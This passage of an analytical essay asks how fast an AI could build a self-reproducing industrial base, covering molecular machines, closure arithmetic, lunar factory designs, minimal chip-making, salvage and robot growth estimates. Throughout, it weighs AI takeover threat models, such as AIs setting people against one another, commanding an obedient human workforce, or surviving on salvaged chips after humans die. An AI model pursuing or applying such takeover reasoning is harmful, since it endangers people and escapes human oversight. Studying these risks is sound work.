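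He began with a much easier case, in which a whole galaxy of superintelligences has a million years. They would of course succeed, he said, if molecular factories are possible at all. The question is then how much less would be enough, such as a solar system or a planet of them. Nobody knows how much research is needed, but a million superintelligences working for a few years would still do far more than humanity has done so far, so he thought it quite plausible that they would succeed. He put the chance at about 50%, and at only about 5% for machines made of diamondoid. He admitted that he had made the number up, and suspected that titotal had done the same.

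The two agreed about the galaxy but disagreed about how quickly an AI could do the laboratory work. In titotal's view, experiments would go at human speed if the AI hired people to run them. To do without them, it would first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build and which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that people would only do the manual work, so the research need not go at a human pace, and that a million superintelligences "with an obedient human nation of servants" might build the laboratory in a year or two.

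Someone in a related argument considered whether 10,000 of the smartest engineers and scientists could design working molecular machines if they had perfect memories and a billion years to think, but could do no useful experiments and only a limited amount of computing. He guessed that they would have a 40% chance. His opponent, who said he was running a company that was trying to develop this technology, thought they had no chance. He compared the task to guessing how many fingers he was holding up behind his back, where more thinking doesn't help because you can't work out the answer from anything you can see.

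The finger analogy is a little unfair, because chemists have published a great deal about how molecules behave and nothing about his hand. But the opponent said that many published results don't hold up when others repeat them, and that without experiments the engineers couldn't tell which ones to believe. That seems a serious problem even for someone with a billion years. Kokotajlo's version is more useful, because a real AI could do some experiments, and people can estimate how many it could do each month.

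### What this means for the gap

If molecular factories are impossible, an AI has to become self-sufficient with ordinary robots, mines and chip factories. The result is much the same if molecular factories are possible but take decades to develop. Even if the ordinary route takes 50 years, which is Lee's median estimate, it would probably be finished before molecular factories, which titotal estimates would take 60. That 60-year estimate leaves out any help from AI, though, and AI would speed up both routes.

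If a superintelligence could develop the machines in a year or two, the gap would protect people only for that long, and only if the AI needed their help in the meantime. Governments would then have to monitor laboratories instead of factories. The LessWrong post suggests a worldwide warning system for the necessary technologies, and argues that determined operators with some international support could delay molecular machines by years. It predicted that its argument would weaken over the decades as factories became more automated, robots improved and researchers learned more about molecular machines. All three areas have advanced since, although the most relevant experiments still add atoms two at a time.

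Several people who take AI takeover seriously say that it doesn't depend on self-copying molecular machines. The LessWrong post says that AIs much weaker than a superintelligence could take control by turning people against one another. Kokotajlo thinks that if molecular machines took ten years or longer to develop, the AIs would probably have found a better way to take over by then. The person who imagined the 10,000 engineers expects weaker AIs to have made humans obsolete before any AI is smart enough to design such machines. The review by titotal was not meant to debunk AI risk as a whole.

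There are also practical reasons to leave molecular machines out of takeover scenarios. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* points out that many people think both superintelligence and nanotechnology are unlikely, so a scenario that needs both seems hardly worth considering. And in Kokotajlo's fast version, the AIs already have an obedient nation working for them. titotal asked why they would need nanotechnology if they could control people that well.

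They might still need it to get rid of those people quickly, without having to build ordinary factories first.

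## What a self-reproducing industrial base must contain

No ordinary machine can copy itself alone, though molecular machines might be able to. A robot might assemble another robot, but it would need parts from many different factories, so the whole collection of mines, factories, power sources and robots has to reproduce together.

Robots have long helped to make robots. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a new Japanese plant where industrial robots would build other industrial robots, with only about 100 people to supervise them. But the plant automated only one step, and other companies still had to supply its steel and electronics. A modern economy can reproduce all its machines, but people work in every part of it. An AI that wanted to do without human workers would have to know how much of that economy to copy.

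### Von Neumann's machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. Some people thought this was logically impossible because the machine would need a description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) explains how von Neumann's machine avoids this. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and carries a tape of instructions. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and throws it back if not. When it finds the right part, it looks for the next one and joins the two. It continues until it has built a second machine with a blank tape, then copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on.

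The machine first follows the instructions on the tape, then copies them mark by mark without interpreting them. The tape therefore has to describe only the machine, not itself. Living cells use DNA in much the same way.

Von Neumann later worked out a mathematical version on a grid of squares, where each square has 29 possible states and responds only to its neighbours. He showed that a pattern on this grid could build any pattern in a very large class, including itself.

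This answers the logical objection but leaves out the hardest practical problem, making the parts, because the sea supplies them already finished. Freitas and Gilbreath's team gave the extreme example of a robot that reproduces by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. How impressive self-copying is depends on what the machine starts with, and a self-sufficient AI would eventually have to start with rock, air, water and sunlight.

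### Closure and its arithmetic

*Closure* is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-reproducing system can supply for itself. There are several kinds:

- Materials closure means that the system can extract every chemical element it needs from its surroundings.
- Parts closure means that it can turn those materials into every component of every machine.
- Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right form.
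- Information closure means that it can run everything without instructions from outside.

A very capable AI would supply much of the information closure, though probably not the tacit knowledge of chip workers. The other kinds of closure depend on physical equipment. A system also has to make enough of each part, and quickly enough. A factory that wears out 100 bearings a month and makes 80 will eventually stop, even though it can make them.

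The last few per cent of closure matter a great deal. If a system makes a share *c* of its own mass and imports the rest, each tonne of machinery contains 1 − *c* tonnes of imports. One imported tonne is therefore enough for 1/(1 − *c*) tonnes of machinery, an amount that rises steeply as *c* approaches 1.

| Closure by mass | Machinery per imported tonne | Imports for a million tonnes of machinery |
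|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes |
| 96% | 25 tonnes | 40,000 tonnes |
| 99% | 100 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |

Raising the share of its own mass that an industry can make from 96% to 99% lets each imported tonne support four times as much industry. At any share below 100%, though, imports have to grow as fast as the industry does. If they stop, the industry can grow only until its stockpile of imported parts runs out, and then it shrinks as the imported parts already in use wear out.

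Filling one gap also tends to create others. If the system can't make a valve, it needs a valve-making machine, which may contain parts that the system can't make either. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind requires an average of 0.5 new kinds to make. The first 1,000 require 500 new kinds, which require 250 more, and so on, until the total reaches 2,000. If the average is 0.9, the total is 10,000, and if it is one or more, the list never ends.

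The list does end, because people and machines together already make every machine in the existing economy. Freitas and Gilbreath's report also argues that the list is finite because all machines contain a finite number of parts, which a finite number of machines can make. That is true, but a finite number can be enormous, and the report left open the minimum size of a machine economy that could supply itself.

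### NASA's lunar factory

The first of the two most detailed designs came from a ten-week summer study that NASA sponsored in 1980. One team designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build a copy of itself from lunar soil, using solar power. Robert Freitas was on the team and co-edited the report.

The factory would start from a *seed*, the smallest set of machines that could grow into a self-reproducing industrial base. Paving robots would melt the soil into slabs for a floor 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig up more soil, and chemical plants would separate it into elements, partly with acid. Furnaces, moulds and lasers would turn the elements into parts, which assembly robots would fit together. Solar cells would form a roof over the whole factory.

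| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15 to 76 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Five paving robots | 12 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1 to 20 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Warehouse, vehicles, other robots and navigation | 3 to 4 |
| Total | 63 to 146 |

The team settled on a 100-tonne seed that, after a year of setup, could make another 100 tonnes of its own components each year. It would need about 1.7 megawatts of power. A description of the whole system would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would now fit on a phone.

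The report calls its figures crude estimates and the design a proof of principle. The team chose the 100-tonne mass rather than calculating it from the design, partly because NASA could have landed about that much on the Moon with four Apollo missions, and partly because it lay between earlier estimates for other designs. The team then estimated the mass of each component and found that the total was consistent with 100 tonnes. The one-year copying time was also a trial value.

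The analysis of materials is more useful. For each element, the team worked out how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to make a kilogram of machinery:

soil needed = share of the element in the machinery ÷ (share in the soil × share recovered)

Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, and the team assumed that the factory could recover 93% of it. For machinery that was 20% aluminium, the factory would need about 3 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. Copper makes up only about 14 parts per million of the soil, so machinery that was 1% copper would require roughly 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram. The lunar design therefore uses aluminium wire instead of copper.

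The amount of soil a factory needs depends on the element that is hardest to get. A factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The team's own design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. With either mixture, the factory could get more than 90% of its materials, by mass, from 14 kilograms of soil or less per kilogram of machinery. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it would often be cheaper to import the last 5% to 10% from Earth.

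An AI on Earth would have richer ores than this, though they are scattered across continents. It could copy the main idea of designing machines around common elements, so that AI production would need fewer mines. But the calculation covers only materials closure, and a factory with plenty of pure silicon may still be unable to make a chip.

Earlier studies of space manufacturing had estimated that factories could reach 90% to 96% closure, but those factories would make other products rather than copies of themselves. Engineers called the remaining 4% to 10% "vitamin parts", because the system needs them in small amounts but can't make them. They include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

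The team designed the factory to run without people because that was the hardest case, but did not insist on it. Workers on Earth could control the robots or supervise a computer that did the routine work, or people could live in the factory and help it reproduce. The team warned that a fully automatic factory might be inefficient without a few people nearby to deal with unexpected problems, and noted that humans are the most compact general-purpose self-replicating systems known.

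### A lunar industry built in stages

The second design starts with much less and doesn't try to copy itself immediately. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes landing a small set of modern machines to build a cruder industry, which would then improve over six generations.

The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes. It has five excavators, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, and a power station. This equipment can make simple machines but not copies of itself. Its alloys are poor, so the machines it makes have to be 2.5 times as heavy to be strong enough. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with the machinery of the 1700s and advancing to the 2000s within a few decades. They think this is feasible because people on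 Earth already have the knowledge and would supply the difficult parts.

| Generation | What the industry can make | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude metals, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines |
| 2 | More of the same | Boxes of electronics |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, some chemicals, crude electronic components | Boxes of electronics |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics, circuit boards | 10%, including all the chips |
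| 4 | Advanced materials, large equipment such as chip-making machines | 5% |
| 5 | Computer chips and robots | 1% |
| 6 | Everything it needs | None |

The slower version of the plan requires sending 12 tonnes from Earth in total and results in 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots on the Moon. The faster version requires 41 tonnes from Earth and results in an industry weighing as much as 40,000 tonnes. If the robots took three times as long to assemble things and the schedule stayed the same, the mass sent from Earth would have to rise to 83 tonnes, because the industry would need more robots at the start.

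Chips come near the end because making them takes heavy, sophisticated equipment. Closure by weight can be misleading. In the paper, electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first 7.7 tonnes, so an industry that could make everything else would have about 95% closure but lack most of what an AI runs on. An AI that reached 95% closure on Earth could still depend on nearly all the people who make chips today.

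An industry that doesn't make its own chips also has to spend more on them as it grows. In Metzger and colleagues' model, the mass of chips that Earth has to send grows exponentially, which is why they insist on eventual full closure. An AI building its industry on Earth wouldn't have to launch chips, but it would have to buy more of them each year from factories that people ran.

The plan depends heavily on human help. People on Earth would control the first robots and supply their cameras, motors, sensors and computers. A radio signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so operators would work in a virtual model of the site while the robots copied their movements. The robots would gradually become more autonomous, but would be fully autonomous only near the end. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) calls it highly desirable to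 have astronauts living nearby while the industry develops.

The paper also leaves out the cost of developing the machines and paying the operators. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 480*, estimates that SpaceX's Starship could land the 12 to 41 tonnes for $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion. He thinks robots could now do more of the work alone than the paper predicted. That seems likely for planning and supervision, where AI has improved greatly. But nobody has built the complete set of machines or tested whether one generation could make the next.

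Metzger and colleagues avoid calling their industry a self-replicator. They point out that no business makes a complete copy of itself, and that a biological species reproduces only with the help of many others. One laboratory could make chips for the entire Moon and send them wherever robots needed them. On Earth, too, an AI would not need a chip factory in every town, but it would have to keep at least one working and connected to the rest of the industrial base.

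### The smallest possible chip industry

Today's chip industry is a poor guide to the minimum a self-reproducing industrial base would need, because companies built it to make the best chips cheaply in huge numbers. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that simplicity would matter more to an AI that had to do without people. He suggests replacing the industry's most complicated machines with simpler ones that are far too slow for a company to use.

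Those complicated machines are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced ones, made by ASML, shine extreme ultraviolet light onto a patterned mask, and mirrors project the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Each machine weighs well over 100 tonnes, more than the entire seed factory NASA proposed.

An electron beam can draw even finer patterns without a mask, but it is slow because it draws them piece by piece. If a beam covered a standard 300-millimetre wafer in squares five nanometres wide, at 100 million squares a second, one layer would take about 11 months. Optical machines expose 100 to 200 wafers an hour. Byrnes imagines square kilometres of warehouses filled with millions of electron-beam machines. That number is about right, because on these assumptions a million single-beam machines would cover about 127 wafers an hour,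 roughly as many as one good optical machine.

The Dutch company Mapper has already developed a much faster machine, which uses thousands of electron beams in parallel. De Boer, Dansberg and colleagues aimed for 10 wafers an hour from each unit. According to *Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (2019), the company's first product had 65,000 beams and could pattern only one wafer an hour, with details fine enough for 28-nanometre chips, which the industry introduced around 2011.

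One wafer an hour is very slow for a company but might be enough for an AI. If a chip needed 50 patterned layers and each finished wafer contained 50 working chips, one machine would produce an average of one chip an hour. A thousand machines would produce almost nine million a year. These old-fashioned chips would be much slower than the newest ones, but they would still have some use, since Google made its first specialised AI chip with a 28-nanometre process.

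The faster machines, however, aren't simple. Slot, Wieland and colleagues explain that Mapper focused its beams with tiny lens arrays, made using techniques similar to those for chips. The machines also needed fast optical data links to switch the beams on and off. An AI would therefore need part of a chip industry before it could build the machines for a new one. It might get through this stage with salvaged equipment.

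Single-beam machines would avoid the lens arrays, but each would need a vacuum chamber, an electron source, a very precise moving table and its own control electronics. If a million of them each needed one day of repairs a year, about 2,700 robots would have to repair them around the clock. That might be reasonable for an AI with a large robot workforce, but it is far beyond one just starting out.

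Electron beams would also replace only one part of chip-making. The AI would still have to purify silicon, grow crystals, deposit and etch thin layers, and produce very clean chemicals. Companies already sell electron-beam machines, and Multibeam's *Our Products* advertises them for jobs such as rapid prototyping, quantum computing and joining several small chips together. Their sale shows that the technology works, but not that it would support a complete industry. Byrnes is probably right that the minimum is much simpler than what exists now, but none of these sources lists the machines it would contain, so it is hard to know how much simpler.

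### Starting with salvage

In a 2025 discussion under one of his essays, Byrnes argued that an AI might not need a chip industry for a long time if it could use the chips that people left behind. A critic had accepted, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence might need only about one chip for each human-level mind, but still thought it would depend on people for at least a year. Without modern industry, the critic said, its robots and solar-powered chips would stop working within weeks or months. If AIs took over before automating the economy, the critic expected them to need at least 300 to 3,000 years to recover, because they would have little computing power and the easily accessible resources would be gone.

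Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which every human dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as von Neumann. It runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. The AI can run another copy of itself whenever the robots find another chip and solar panel, and the robots can build more robots from scavenged parts for the copies to control.

He asked what would break within weeks or months. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and graphics chips reportedly last for decades. The AI could make its chips last longer by keeping them cool and free of dust. It would find more chips in nearby houses and then, he thought, hundreds of millions in data centres. If one robot broke, the other could repair it. He suggested that crude robots might be good enough, citing $20,000 fingerless machines built by students that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control.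 He accepted that the AI would take a long time to produce new chips, but said it would have as long as it needed.

The critic answered that the electricity grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI without power for its building projects after two weeks at most. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. He admitted that many home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, but said a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels, so the AI should be able to as well.

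The critic then conceded that he had missed the assumption that the AI was off the grid. He agreed that in that case it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly, and that a misaligned AI would therefore threaten humanity's existence.

His concession removes the grid as an objection, but neither of them worked out whether two robots could build a third or how long the chips would last. The result depends mostly on three assumptions.

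#### How many chips a mind needs

A data centre chip may use 700 watts. A solar panel rated at 400 watts averages about 70 watts over day and night, so one chip would need about ten panels, plus batteries to run after dark. This is more equipment than Byrnes describes, but it would still fit on a large roof.

The critic expected the first dangerous AIs to need far more computing power than Byrnes does. If one AI needed 10,000 chips, it would use 7 megawatts, the average output of 100,000 panels. Two robots that together connected 20 panels a day would take almost 14 years to finish, and the AI would already have to be running to direct them. So such an AI could start only from a data centre that already had independent power. In another discussion of salvage, one participant thought the computer from a self-driving car would be about enough to run a robot. If so, Byrnes's scenario becomes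 much more plausible.

#### Whether the robots can replace themselves

A robot population grows only if the average robot builds more than one replacement before it wears out. One participant in a discussion of this point suspected that each generation would be less reliable and precise than the last, and that building it would wear down the original robot.

Suppose the first two robots build an average of 1.5 successors each, and declining quality reduces the number built per robot by 20% with each generation. Successive generations then contain about 2, 3, 3.6, 3.5, 2.7 and 1.6 robots, and the population soon dies out. If quality stayed the same, the sixth generation would have about 15 robots and the population would keep growing. The AI could avoid much of this decline by using precise human-made motors and gears, or by finding a factory full of finished robots. But a robot's ability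 to cook a meal by remote control is weak evidence that it can rebuild a worn gearbox, and AI-controlled robots are worst at precise handling.

#### How long the salvage lasts

An industry with low closure can still grow by salvage, using what people left behind as its imports. But the supply is limited, and it decays. If an AI started with 100 million working chips and lost 5% of them each year, it would have about 7.7 million after 50 years. That would be plenty if each mind needed one chip, but enough for only about 770 minds if each needed 10,000.

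The critic's original 300 years would be much more dangerous for the AI. If it lost 5% of its remaining chips each year, only about 20 chips out of the 100 million would still work at the end, compared with almost five million if it lost 1% a year, so the AI's survival until it could make new chips might depend on careful storage. Many other things would wear out sooner, especially car batteries, which usually last only a few years.

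With two robots, a fall or a fire could also end the attempt early. Byrnes expects that an AI would realistically have many chips and robots spread around the world. If 50 groups each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99.5%. Their chances wouldn't be independent, though, because the groups would probably use similar robots and lack the same knowledge. An AI that could safely wait until it had working factories would have good reason to do so.

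## How fast robots and factories could multiply

An AI that chose to wait for working factories would depend on people until it had them, because people would at first have to build the robots, in factories much like today's. Growth could become much faster once robots could build more robots and factories. Estimates of that later growth are very high, but they start from the point when machines can do every job, and nobody knows when that will be.

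### Robots that people build

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production was growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
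| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend. It starts from very few robots, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, since companies already use them for inspection and security.

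Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots can do most manual jobs, so that demand is nearly unlimited and money is no obstacle. Manufacturers would still have to build factories, which takes six to nine months in China when everyone hurries. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

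Most robot parts are plentiful, but precision gearboxes are scarce. An electric motor spins fast with little force, so each major joint needs a gearbox to trade speed for force. The fairly basic humanoid in the report needs six gearboxes of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first type and about 2 million of the second each year. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 figure, but only if no other industry uses any. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot might need at least three times as many gearboxes. Simpler hands are enough for warehouse work but may not be for repairing chip-making machines.

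Gearbox makers don't need the clean rooms that chip makers do, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand were high enough.

They also looked at how much faster factories have expanded production in emergencies. US fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and by a factor of 2.8 a year afterwards. Synthetic rubber production went from no growth to growing by a factor of 4.65 a year, but the industry took four years to build even with government money. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. The same increase, starting at the end of 2027, would bring production to 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030.

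The time needed to build factories and make gearboxes suggests a lower range. Denain and Rivière say that making 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

These figures assume that humans do all the engineering, management and labor. They leave out robots that help to build robots, and any superintelligent AI that might run the factories better, so they are probably too low for an AI-led effort. But robots would have to become good at most manual work by the end of 2027, which would require a large improvement on π0.7's 60% to 80% success rate on new tasks.

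Even 10 million humanoids would not replace everyone an AI needs. At the speeds Epoch AI gives for today's robots, a humanoid working 20 hours a day does the work of about 0.4 to 1.2 full-time workers. Ten million could therefore replace about 4 to 12 million people, but Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions. Several years of production at that rate might be enough if the robots could do all the jobs.

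### Two estimates of a one-year doubling

Once machines can do all the physical work, the limit on growth is how fast the whole stock of robots, factories and power stations can reproduce itself. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that this stock could at first double in about a year. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

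Its preferred estimate compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value of what the factory makes. If a $1 billion factory could make $500 million worth of new factory equipment a year, it would take two years to produce its own value:

doubling time = value of capital ÷ value of yearly output

US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, which gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years. Forethought's table inverts this ratio and its text gives the amounts in billions instead of trillions, but its conclusion follows from the correct version. Forethought then guesses that AI management would make the factories two to four times as productive, which would reduce the doubling time to between six months and a year.

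The other estimate is of how soon a robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought supposes that a robot could do six times as much work, by working day and night and matching the best workers, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But the price of a robot today covers only a small share of the factory's cost, because the manufacturer can spread that cost over ten years or so. To double the number of robots in a few months, a company would need new factories at once and would have to pay extra to build them quickly. Forethought thinks this raises the doubling time to one or two years, but then lowers its estimate to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price. It puts less weight on this method, and the estimate is rough. The main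 text gives a doubling time of about a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years".

Robots could also multiply faster than their reinvested earnings could fund. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if a robot repaid its cost within six months, outside investors would rush to pay for more. Growth would then depend at first on how fast anyone could build robots rather than on money, and gearbox supply and factory construction could still limit it.

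### Binder's calculation from industrial records

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made the most detailed estimate. He used US government tables of what each industry buys from the others and what buildings and equipment it has.

His method is easiest to understand with an imaginary economy that has only one industry. To make one unit of output a year, the industry uses up *a* units of its own output as inputs, such as steel and electricity. It also needs *k* units of capital, such as machines and buildings, and a share *d* of that capital wears out each year. After replacing what it has used up and worn out, the industry has 1 − *a* − *dk* units left over to invest. Each extra unit of yearly output requires another *k* units of capital, so the growth rate is:

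g = (1 − a − dk) / k

Suppose *a* is 0.5, *k* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.08. The industry has 0.452 units left over, so it grows at a rate of about 0.75 a year. Because new machines immediately help make more machines, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by this rate, or about 11 months.

The real calculation covers about 400 industries, so it replaces *a*, *k* and *d* with tables of numbers. Von Neumann found a way to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries in such an economy can grow together, and how large each industry must be. A fast-growing economy makes far more machinery and metal than ours does, and hardly any consumer goods.

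Binder replaces the workers by adding an industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. He assumes that a $30,000 robot working around the clock does the work of about four people, and that a server with eight AI chips can do the thinking of about 130.

| Binder's assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| US production methods of 2017, with everything reinvested | About a year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under two years |
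| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one |

His technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, combines several of these corrections. With construction delays and more expensive mining, the economy doubles in about 14 months if factories run as hard as they could in an emergency, and in nine months if they run nonstop.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would have no workers. Binder argues that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. That prediction about technology may be right.

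Binder assumes robots much better than today's, each doing the work of four people. A robot that did the work of only 0.4 to 1.2 people would cost roughly 3 to 10 times as much per person replaced. When Binder tested a tenfold increase in the cost of both robots and computing, the economy still doubled in just over two years with factories working their present hours. Slow or expensive robots therefore don't change his result much. Robots that couldn't do some jobs would be a bigger problem, because the calculation assumes that machines can do everything.

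A commenter on the technical paper expected the most advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, because the chip industry is very complex and takes a long time to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, so the economy could start expanding chip production early and expand it by more than usual. The commenter wasn't convinced that extra spending could make up for the delays. Binder acknowledged that he might have missed a bottleneck within one of the broader industries in his tables.

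This is a serious gap in the evidence about whether an AI could become self-sufficient. The tables describe average American production methods in dollars, so they can't be used to estimate how long robots would take to learn to build one of ASML's lithography machines. Another commenter suggested that production of older kinds of chip would be much easier to expand, which fits Byrnes's argument that an AI could make do with a simpler chip industry.

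### Getting there from today's economy

The doubling times above apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has plenty of shops, houses and offices, but too few factories that make machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder calculates how fast that mix could change, assuming that machines can do every job from the first day and that people's living standards stay at least as high as they are now.

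He measures the size of the economy by its energy production, because every industry needs energy and power stations are slow to build. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, but energy production would take more than two years, even if the economy reinvested everything it could and new equipment worked immediately. With realistic delays and some growth in consumption, it would take four to five years. If half of output went into investment and new capital took six months to come into use, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the next 2.3. The number of robots would pass 20 million after about four years and reach the hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

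An AI that had seized control might not care about living standards, so it could invest more of the economy's output. But Binder finds that investing more than about 70% hardly helps, because the industries that make machines can expand only so fast. Most existing buildings and equipment are also unsuitable for reuse. If his model allows them to be dismantled for materials, energy production doubles at most a few months earlier. So even an AI that left people very little would need a few years to turn today's economy into one that grows at full speed.

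Binder also has a simpler model that is closer to the case of an AI building its own industry. Investors put a fixed share of US output into separate robot-run factories, and those factories reinvest everything they make. If the share is 13%, roughly what the country now spends on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1%, or around $30 billion a year, doubling takes about twelve years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only about seven years because most of the growth comes from the factories reinvesting what they make.

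An AI might not need factories that large, but it would need a complete set of them, and neither of Binder's models includes an estimate of how small a complete set could be.

### How growth could speed up

The growth rate would probably rise as engineers found cheaper ways to make robots. Forethought assumes that when robots become twice as easy to make, their number grows twice as fast. It guesses from the history of other industries that robots would become twice as easy to make after every one to five doublings in their number. Costs in the economy as a whole have halved about once every three doublings.

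Going from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings. If the first doubling takes a year, the total time depends heavily on how often the growth rate doubles.

| Growth rate doubles after | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Never | 10 years |
| Every fifth doubling | 7.5 years |
| Every third doubling | 5.4 years |
| Every doubling | 2.0 years |

In the third case, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and the last takes six weeks. If the pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so something must slow the growth before then.

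Construction time is one of the things that would. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* gives a simple formula for an economy that reinvests everything but has to wait a time *T* before new capital starts working:

g = r × e^(−gT)

Here *r* is the growth rate without any delay. A delay slows growth proportionally more when growth is faster, because a factory still under construction could otherwise have been making more factories. With a six-month delay, a doubling time of 11 months becomes 15 months, three months becomes six, and one week becomes about two months. If the delay stayed at six months throughout, the ten doublings that take 5.4 years in the table would take about eight years.

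The delay in this formula is an average across everything that goes into a factory. If a factory takes a year to build, the first steel is installed about a year before it opens and the last machine only a few days before, so the average delay is about six months. AI-directed construction could shorten the delay. Binder thinks robots working around the clock could finish factories in three to six months, close to the 168 days that Tesla's Shanghai plant took. Some steps, such as waiting for concrete to harden, would still take as long as they do now.

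Binder also looks for ways to grow faster without inventing anything. An economy without human workers needs no offices. It also has little use for machines that last 30 years, because after a few doublings most of its machines will be new anyway. It can build cheaper ones that wear out sooner. It can also go back to older methods that used more workers and less equipment, because robots would make labour cheap. A steel mill from 1947 might suit it better than a modern one. Together these changes reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months. He is confident about eliminating offices but much less sure how flimsy the machines could be.

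It is harder to estimate how much faster than people a superintelligence could learn to make robots cheaply. If it learned ten times as much from each robot it built, it might improve faster at every stage, or it might just start further along the same learning curve. The historical data can't show which would happen, because it all comes from companies run by people.

### The fastest possible growth

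Forethought bases its upper limit on a comparison with fruit flies, which double within days, though this comparison failed to convince Epoch AI. It also cites rats, which are stronger and cleverer than fruit flies and can double their numbers in about six weeks. Forethought therefore treats days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that engineers might do better than evolution, because evolution can't go through a short-term disadvantage to reach a design that speeds up reproduction later.

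These comparisons leave out what the animals need from outside. A laboratory fruit fly eats food that people grow and prepare, like a robot factory that has its parts delivered. A microscopic alga makes its own food and can double in a few hours, but as Binder points out, it can't generate electricity or make large rigid structures.

One of his readers, an engineer, had another reason to expect fast growth. He estimated that a machine shop could make another machine shop in about a year, or considerably less if it ran day and night. He also argued that most industrial processes run five times faster if everything is five times smaller, and calculated that a small machine shop could double in about five weeks. But some processes, such as heating materials in ovens, don't speed up like this when shrunk, and the miniature economy would eventually have to make full-sized goods.

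Binder's study of solar power, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, is more useful because it starts from actual materials. The time solar panels take to generate the energy used to make them limits how fast a solar-powered economy can grow. Binder puts this time at 1.6 years for present solar plants in a fully electric economy, longer than for any other industry. He then designs the lightest system he can. Its panels last one year instead of 25, because in an economy that doubles every few months, they only have to last long enough to power the making of their replacements. With batteries and 1,000-kilometre power lines, the system generates the energy used to make it in about ten days.

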